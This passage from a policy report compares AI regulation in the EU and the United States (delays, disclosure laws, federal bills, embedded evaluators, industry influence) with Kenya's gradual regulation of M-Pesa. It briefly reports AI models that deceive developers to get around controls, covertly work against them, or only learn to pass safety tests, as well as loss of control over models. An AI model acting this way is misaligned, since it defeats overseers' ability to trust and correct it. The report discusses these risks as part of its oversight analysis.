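The dates support the first reading on one point. The standards were clearly late by April 2025, so the August 2026 deadline wasn't needed to reveal the delay. The deadline did add pressure, but that pressure led to an extension before any standard was finished. December 2027 will be a better test. If the remaining standards are ready by then, the new date will have worked as a correction. If they aren't and the EU postpones the duties again, companies will have good reason to doubt any date it sets.

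Lawmakers also considered tying the start of the duties to the standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an analysis by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, describes how the Commission wanted to confirm that standards and other compliance tools were available. Companies would then have had up to six or 12 months, depending on the type of system. Even without standards, the duties would have started by final dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Under the Commission's plan, the duties could have started earlier if the standards were ready, but companies could not have known in advance when. Companies that help to write standards would also have had a reason to work slowly until the final dates.

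The Commission already wanted lighter rules before the standards were late. A briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) traces the amendment to a Commission plan of February 2025 to make European companies more competitive by cutting regulatory burdens. The standards bodies missed their first deadline two months later, which gave the Commission a practical reason to postpone these rules. The delay is therefore weaker evidence about early regulation than either reading suggests, because it partly reflects a change in political priorities.

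Postponement also harms the people the law was meant to protect. For 16 more months, a bank can turn down loan applicants using a credit-scoring program that does not meet the new duties, and those applicants will not get their loans when the duties finally begin. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply in the meantime. But the effect can outlast the delay, because a system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have 16 more months to launch systems that may not have to meet the duties for years.

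### AI sandboxes

The AI Act has its own version of the regulatory sandbox, in which a company and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing an AI system under supervision. The original law gave each member state until August 2026 to have at least one sandbox running, and the amendment extended the deadline to August 2027.

The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, open a sandbox for the whole EU. The sandbox would serve systems that the AI Office itself supervises, such as an assistant a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Small and medium-sized companies would get priority. Companies can also test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, and the amendment extended this option to AI in regulated products. If a test uses personal data, the data protection authority must help supervise it.

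The new dates leave little time to learn from the sandboxes. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have four months before the duties for high-risk uses begin. A company could use that time to find out whether its CV-sorting software meets the rules, but the authority could hardly run several tests, compare the results and get the rules changed. For AI in products the gap is 12 months, which is more realistic.

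Kenya's central bank watched M-Pesa to decide what its general rules should be. The EU has already written its general rules, so its sandboxes will mostly help companies comply with them and show authorities where the rules are unclear. The sandboxes could still supply evidence for later amendments if authorities publish what they learn and record harms as well as the funding and survival figures common in studies of financial sandboxes.

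### Disclosure first in three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate AI more narrowly than the EU. Their laws cover only frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and leave most uses of AI to other laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three laws with a federal draft. The table combines that comparison with details from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, and *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers.

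| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Largely the same | Largely the same |
| Size test for the fullest duties | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | A revenue threshold |
| What developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Largely the same | Largely the same |
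| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | No yearly audit | No yearly audit | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for later violations |

A safety framework is a company's own plan for preventing catastrophes. The company must explain which model abilities it would consider dangerous, how it would reduce the danger, how it protects the model from theft, and who in the company makes these decisions. It must review the framework every year. The laws don't set a maximum level of risk for a model, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

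These laws are early, light and open to any company. They resemble the part of Kenya's letter to Safaricom that required records and monthly figures, but they have no equivalent of the trust account. The penalties are also small, since a $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and much less for the largest developers.

Disclosure laws do have an advantage over the AI Act's high-risk duties, because companies can comply without waiting for technical standards. A developer can write down its safety plan even if nobody agrees on the best way to test a model. This is probably why California's law could take effect within months of its passage, while the EU had to postpone the high-risk duties.

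Under these laws, regulators may get less information about near misses than they need. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the states' definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. If thieves copied a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, the developer might not have to report the theft until someone used the copy to hurt people. A regulator trying to learn from experience would want to know at once. One exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which the states count as a reportable incident.

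Differences between the laws have so far been a modest burden for companies. A developer that discovered a serious incident on 1 March would have to tell New York and Illinois by 4 March and California by 16 March, but it could report to all three by 4 March. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the states are in effect setting national standards. This is plausible for published frameworks, since a company is unlikely to write a different safety plan for each state. The burden could grow if more states add conflicting audit or testing rules.

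### Why nobody can yet measure the effect on safety

Only California's law was in force during 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, the first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and the EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027. People can hardly tell yet whether any of these laws has made AI safer, though they can check whether a company has published a framework and whether a government has kept to its own timetable.

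More time will not fully solve this problem, because there is no good comparison group. Mobile money researchers could compare Kenya with Nigeria, or villages that had many agents with villages that had few. But the largest AI developers all sell their models in both California and Europe, so nearly all of them face the same laws. Several had also published safety frameworks before any law required them. If a developer now tests its models more carefully, the cause could be SB 53, the AI Act, pressure from customers or a frightening result in its own laboratory.

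Incident counts will also be hard to interpret. Reports to California may rise because models are becoming more dangerous or because companies are getting better at noticing and reporting problems. A year without reports could mean that nothing serious happened, that the law defined incidents too narrowly or that a company failed to report one. Catastrophes are also expected to be rare, so years could pass without one even if the law were useless.

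Smaller effects would be easier to measure than a reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Researchers could check whether companies changed their frameworks after an audit, or whether a reported incident led other developers to fix the same weakness. The Illinois audits could provide some of this evidence if their findings become public. For the EU's high-risk rules, researchers could compare rates of bias in hiring software before and after December 2027.

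### Federal bills and the fight over state laws

In the United States, the argument over when to regulate AI has become partly an argument over whether the federal government or the states should write the rules. A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Preemption can replace state rules with federal ones, or remove them and put little in their place.

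Congress first considered the second kind. A proposal in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to drop it. According to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026), President Trump called in November 2025 for a single federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and a month later he signed an executive order aimed at a national policy that would burden companies as little as possible.

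In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI but changed their tone after the announcement. In June the White House set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share certain models with the government before release.

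That month two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would turn much of the state laws' content into federal law and add audits by licensed independent organisations. In exchange, it would override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This would stop states from enforcing existing laws as well as new ones, though people often call it a freeze. The main laws overridden would be SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

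State laws on how companies offer or use AI would remain valid, though the boundary between these and laws on AI development is unclear. A state could still require a chatbot to tell users that they are talking to a machine. If the state required a company to train the chatbot differently, a court might count that as regulating development.

The draft drew criticism from people who wanted stronger federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock considered it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. The draft would weaken the reporting rules in New York and Illinois, where developers have three days to report an incident, by generally giving them 15 days,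 as California does.

Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft for seven weeks and, according to a press release that Capitol Releases carried, narrowed its preemption. Obernolte introduced the result in July as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines the two upper tiers by a company's finances over the previous three years:

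- A large frontier developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had done so.
- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A licensed independent organisation would also assess whether its precautions were good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh the risk of catastrophe.

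The second test is much stricter than anything in the state laws, because a company could fail it while keeping every promise in its own framework. It is also much harder to apply, because an assessor would have to weigh benefits such as faster drug research against a small chance that the model helps someone build a biological weapon. There is no accepted method for doing this, so the FRONTIER Act could have the same problem as the AI Act. The bill would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, only 180 days to write the rules for licensing assessors and the minimum requirements for assessments.

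The bill does include ways for regulators to learn. The Under Secretary would have to review the rules for safety frameworks every year, and would have to revoke an assessor's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. The bill's definition of an incident also includes stolen weights and loss of control over a model, even if no one is harmed. But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds for coverage, not lower them. If better methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, that model could fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

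A security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face gave supporters a new argument for acting quickly. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam asks for a committee vote in September and new language on keeping models contained. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached a full House vote.

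Senate negotiators were meanwhile considering a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The draft would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in court. State AI laws would be overridden. The negotiators, who included Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

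A power to block releases would be more like the models of Guerreiro and colleagues, in which a regulator decides whether an algorithm may go into wide use, than like the state disclosure laws. It could prevent an irreversible mistake that a report within 72 hours could only describe. But the government would need tests good enough to identify a dangerous model. Without them, it would either block safe models or approve harmful ones.

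The midterm elections in November changed the prospects for all these proposals. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Smith expects the mix of state laws to continue but sees a better chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight. For the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill will still have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light rules. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a strict law would need substantial Republican support.

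The FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass it, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The New York and Illinois laws will be in force by then. The new Congress could still override them, but companies will already have prepared to report within 72 hours, and members from those states would have to explain why a federal law should give companies longer.

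## What AI regulators can see and how companies shape the rules

Kenya's central bank could check M-Pesa's safety partly by comparing customers' total balances with the cash in the trust account. The two had to match, and Safaricom sent in figures every month. Nobody has found a similar numerical check for frontier AI models. Governments learn about these models mainly from documents the developers write and from outside testers the developers agree to let in.

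### What developers publish and report

AI developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what they found. They pick the tests and decide what to leave out. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge which findings qualify.

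The state laws set no maximum level of risk, so developers have similar freedom in their safety frameworks. California's SB 53 also lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the frameworks they publish, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years.

Regulators receive some information that the public does not. Incident reports go straight to the state, and the law defines what counts as an incident. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send California a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models before release.

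These summaries and reports are the closest AI equivalent of Safaricom's monthly returns. But they mostly contain the developer's own judgement about risk rather than counts of customers and transactions, and the regulator has no equivalent of a bank statement to check that judgement against.

Public and private versions of the same document can also leave different impressions. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under double and added that Anthropic might plausibly have exceeded that. An outside evaluator who read the private version calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate,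 but a lawmaker who read it could not have known how close Anthropic was to doubling its pace.

### Government testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. They are public bodies but not regulators. If they find a serious problem, they can warn the developer and their own government, but they cannot stop the release.

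Access can also depend on another government. For a few weeks, Britain risked losing early access to the most capable models because of a decision in Washington. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House wanted American officials to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers did. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute. The administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

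The American government's own arrangement is harder to judge. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News later reported that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell who picks the tests or what happens if a model fails one.

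### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Embedded evaluators can examine both because they work inside the company.

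Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, "employee-like" access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Regulators face the same information gap, though here a nonprofit takes the regulator's place. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. The six employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

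These terms are better than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic block the review altogether, though Anthropic made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four had a right to approve the final report, but any of them could have left partway through without the public finding out.

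The new access produced its first major report in November. METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through. The check would have shown how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

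Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep out information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern about competitors, but it doesn't justify withholding detailed evidence about faster research from a government. Bank supervisors routinely read confidential records that they never publish, and an AI regulator with similar powers and duties could do the same.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the assignments:

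- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will have six people there for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the company's internal tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people.
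- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks, and Transluce writes that their access is not comparable to an employee's. They can ask for more access as they go, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

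Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complains that nobody has access to the company's internal chat and that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

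| Source of information | Who chooses the scope | Who can redact | Does a public body receive the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer, within topics set by law | The developer | The published version, and in the EU more from companies that signed the code |
| System card | The developer | The developer | The published version |
| Incident report | The law | Nobody, in the report to the state | Yes |
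| Government testing institute | The institute and developer, by agreement | Terms mostly unpublished | Yes, but the institute cannot block a release |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, within the access Anthropic allows | Anthropic, within set categories | No known duty to share it |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | OpenAI, on request | No known duty to share it |

Evaluators also need the companies' goodwill. METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, but a company can decline to invite them back. METR admits that during the exercise with four companies it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. One member of its team at Anthropic received a job offer from the company and declined it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc,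 2026) points out that Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. This kind of dependence can make supervisors more lenient without anyone lobbying them, though none of this shows that any finding was wrong.

### Tests that date quickly

Even with full access, regulators would still have to work out what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

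In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the evidence, which included a survey about use of the model. The survey's sample was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field.

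The reassurance also applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR again judged the risk of catastrophe to be low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. But METR thought the models Anthropic had by 15 July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A regulator relying on the February finding would have had outdated information within five months.

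METR's November study shows how uncertain such measurements are even with good access. METR compared the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, using an index that combines many tests.

| Method | New pace, as a multiple of the old one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
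| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

If a law imposed stricter duties once a company's pace of improvement had doubled, the duties might apply to Anthropic by METR's overall judgement, but they would not if the estimate included other developers' models. If the law counted only the part of the speed-up that AI had caused, the regulator would also have to estimate that share, which METR guesses is perhaps 80%. Safaricom could also have disputed how to count an active customer, but that would not have changed whether customers' money was fully backed.

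Tests become less useful as models improve. Once models answer nearly every question in a test correctly, a large improvement in ability barely changes the score, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's tests are increasingly reaching this point. A result may also become outdated even if the model stays the same. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in October that better software around a weaker model could let it outperform a stronger one. A company could therefore make an approved model more dangerous without retraining it.

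This limits what a regulator can safely write into law. A duty to score below a fixed mark on a named test might mean very little in two years, while a duty to report thefts or let in an inspector should still make sense.

### Evidence of companies' influence

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). In 15 of the interviews, experts described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI unregulated or weakly regulated. The interviews record what these experts believed in 2024, before most of the current laws existed, and do not establish that companies' influence changed any particular law.

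Documents can be more revealing because they show what a company asked for. In 2023 TIME magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent in 2022 to EU officials negotiating the AI Act. OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though it could be used in high-risk ways. Much the same position appears in the final Act, which has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. But other companies wanted this too, so the similarity does not show that OpenAI's paper changed the outcome. In May 2023, while those negotiations continued, Altman urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. OpenAI was therefore calling for strict rules in the US while trying to limit them in the EU.

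OpenAI and Anthropic have rapidly increased their spending on US federal lobbying from a small base, according to their disclosures. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million for the same years. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, reported about $26 million in 2025. The disclosure forms list topics and total spending, but not what the lobbyists asked for or how much a company spent on each bill.

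AI companies and their investors also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million during 2025, about 20 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying that year. The committee wants a single national AI law. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta had reportedly committed $65 million to state races by February 2026. In the same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. These figures predate most of the 2026 campaign.

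They also show that the industry is divided, though the side that wants lighter rules had far more money. The effect of that money is harder to determine. A candidate who wins with a committee's help might have won anyway. A committee may also have influence without spending anything, if legislators drop a bill for fear of an expensive campaign against them.

### Capture by early rules or by delay

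People who worry about regulatory capture draw opposite conclusions about when to regulate. Some fear early rules because few people outside the leading companies understand a new technology. Those companies can steer lawmakers towards requirements that they already meet and that smaller rivals can't afford. A compliance programme that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 20% from one with $50 million. Once the rules are in place, the leading companies have a reason to defend them.

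Others fear that rules will come too late, because each year of growth brings the industry more money and customers and makes the government more dependent on it. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on federal lobbying in 2025 as in 2023. The industry may not even need to lobby, judging by the Kenyan credit law that left out the largest phone lenders.

These arguments lead to different predictions, so evidence could help decide between them. If early rules are the greater danger, we would expect large developers to ask for costly duties and oppose exemptions for small companies, and fewer companies to enter the market once the rules take effect. If delay is the greater danger, we would expect large developers to mostly fight duties on themselves, and similar proposals to fare worse as the industry gets richer. Researchers could compare companies' comments on each draft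 with the final text, and follow one kind of provision through several years of bills.

So far, there is little evidence that incumbents are using American AI laws to shut out rivals. The California and New York laws impose their fullest duties only on companies above a revenue threshold, so those duties fall on the leading companies and not on newcomers. Incumbents may instead have influenced what the laws require. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires a safety framework of the kind the company already published. A law modelled on current practice requires little change from the leading companies.

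There is more evidence that companies resist duties on themselves, but they have not always succeeded. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December, the governor negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. The industry had lobbied against the bill, though the governor may have had her own reasons for bringing it closer to California's law.

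Yearly outside audits, however, became law only after the industry had grown. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required them, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024 after OpenAI, Meta and several investors opposed it. Illinois enacted such a requirement in July 2026, when developers were far richer. This counts against the simplest version of the argument that delay makes rules harder to pass. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a frightening new model, three months earlier may have helped the Illinois law pass, but regulators can't count on such an event.

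Rules for embedded evaluators may provide a better test, because hardly any have been written yet. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. It has more experience of this than any government, but it would be helping to write the rules for its own inspection. If later laws let companies keep the final say over redactions, incumbents will have shaped an early rule in their own favour. The fear of acting too late will look better founded if lawmakers try to remove that power and a well-funded campaign stops them.

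## Arguments over carrying the mobile money lesson to AI

Kenya let M-Pesa run for seven years before finishing its rules, and the service stayed safe. That record supports waiting to regulate AI only where AI regulators have the advantages Kenya's central bank had, and they lack several of them.

| Condition | M-Pesa in Kenya, 2007–08 | Frontier AI, 2026 | Is waiting as safe for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
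| Power to withhold permission | Safaricom waited for the central bank's letter | Developers need no approval to release a general-purpose model in the US or the EU | No |
| Size of harm | Mainly the loss of small balances | From an unfairly refused loan to a catastrophe | Only for the smaller harms |
| Reversibility | The government could have repaid lost money | Some harms are permanent, and nobody can recall released weights | Only for reversible harms |
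| Speed of growth | Customers multiplied by 26 in 17 months, but the service changed little | New models bring new abilities, sometimes without warning | No |
| Number of regulators | One central bank made most of the decisions | Many state, national and international bodies share the work | Partly |
| Quality of data | Monthly figures that a bank balance could confirm | Mostly developers' documents and outside tests | No |
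| Limits on exposure | Caps on each transfer | Possible while a model stays on the developer's computers | Only until the weights are out |

### Permission and the size of the harm

Test-and-learn assumes that the regulator can refuse a launch. Kenya's central bank had doubtful legal powers, but Safaricom needed a bank to hold its customers' money and shopkeepers to serve them, so it could hardly have launched against the central bank's wishes. An AI developer doesn't need partners like these to release a model. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that a few private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments still control markets and infrastructure, so they could claim a say in those decisions. But a government that wanted to copy Kenya would probably first have to pass a law giving it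 the power to refuse, which Kenya's central bank had informally.

A mistake would also have cost little in Kenya at first. At the average balance of August 2008, five million customers would have held about a billion shillings, or $13 million. If all of it had vanished, people would have suffered and trust in mobile money might have collapsed, but the government could probably have repaid everyone.

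Some AI harms are similar in that regulators can see them and respond. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations among the risks with clear evidence of harm. It describes the evidence as less clear, but growing, for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control over AI. Waiting to observe the harm could do the most damage with these risks. The evidence on hacking has changed since then, and Chesterman notes that Anthropic's Mythos model was starting to alter governments' calculations by mid-2026.

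### Released weights

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible step in AI. While a model stays on its developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse, fix a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and train away its safeguards. A court could order the developer to take down the original file, but this would not delete copies others had already downloaded.

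Suppose a tester discovers six months after release that a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer could block those requests that day if it hosted the model, but if it had published the weights, it couldn't take back the copies people already had. Publishing the weights also reduces what a regulator can learn, because the developer may no longer know how people use the model. It therefore undermines both the learning and the correction that test-and-learn depends on.

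Most released models will never cause a catastrophe, and publishing their weights lets outside researchers study them and small companies build on them without depending on a large rival. A permanent ban on publishing weights would repeat some of the damage Nigeria did by keeping phone companies out of mobile money. A developer could instead host a new model for some months, let outsiders test it, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. This delays publication but keeps the decision open while people learn. It works less well if thieves copy the weights first or a rival publishes an equally capable model.

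### Speed, regulators and limits

M-Pesa multiplied its customers by 26 in less than a year and a half. That is faster growth than in the computing power used to train AI models, which Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, report grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. But the five-millionth customer used M-Pesa for much the same things as the first, while a larger AI model can do things that smaller ones couldn't. Kolt and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25% of a set of hard mathematics problems when earlier models had managed 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for several years. A regulator who monitors one model carefully may therefore still know little about what the next one can do.

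AI also has many regulators, and companies can look for permissive ones. M-Pesa needed agents in Kenyan villages, so Safaricom could not have served Kenya from a country with looser rules. But a company can offer an AI model there from a data centre abroad. International agreements have done little to solve this problem. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations count in which seven rich countries had joined all seven leading international AI initiatives and about a hundred countries had joined none. One advantage of having many regulators is that they can learn from each other, as Ghana did from Kenya.

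The data on AI are also worse than the data on mobile money were. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index on which major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. New disclosure laws have probably raised the risk score since then.

A government could cap exposure to a hosted model by limiting how many people use it or what it may do, such as making payments without a person's approval. Such caps would not address danger inside the company, where staff use new models before anyone else. Bommasani and colleagues note that biosecurity rules cover laboratory research whether or not anything leaves the lab.

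### Cases chosen for how they ended

People write about Kenya because M-Pesa succeeded, and they might have drawn the opposite lesson from another technology. Tobacco is a useful comparison because the dates are clear. According to Bommasani and colleagues, strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. That year, cigarette makers paid for public statements stressing the uncertainty of the science, even though their own research had confirmed the harm.

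The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. The first federal regulation came in 1966, 12 years after the study, and required only a mild one-line warning on each packet. The industry had lobbied for that line and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on packets. The weaker federal rules also overrode stronger state efforts, and critics of federal AI preemption fear the same outcome now. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general for an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years, but the money could not restore the health of people who had smoked for decades while the companies denied the danger.

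Cigarettes were an old and popular product by the 1950s. The government failed to act firmly on existing evidence, which is a different problem from learning too slowly about a new technology. For AI, this is a warning about the second half of test-and-learn, the promise to write stricter rules once the evidence justifies them. Kenya's central bank made a similar promise about M-Pesa and mostly kept it, but the country's digital borrowers waited nine years for a law that left out the largest lenders. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives.

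The drug thalidomide is a closer parallel for a new product with irreversible effects. Eguiluz and colleagues write that over 10,000 babies were born with severe abnormalities because of it. Monitoring after release could not have helped the children already affected. The United States responded by requiring rigorous clinical trials before a drug could go on sale.

Early internet security is another case of delay. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread to 5–10% of all connected machines within a day, exploiting the kind of weakness that researchers had warned about for years. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but the internet's basic design stayed the same, and it was very hard to change by the time companies and the public depended on it. Bommasani and colleagues put the cost of this missed chance at "millions of dollars annually" and then cite consumer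 losses of 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars for the United States. Early design choices can't account for all of the larger figure. The open design also helped the internet spread, and a stricter one might have cost a great deal too.

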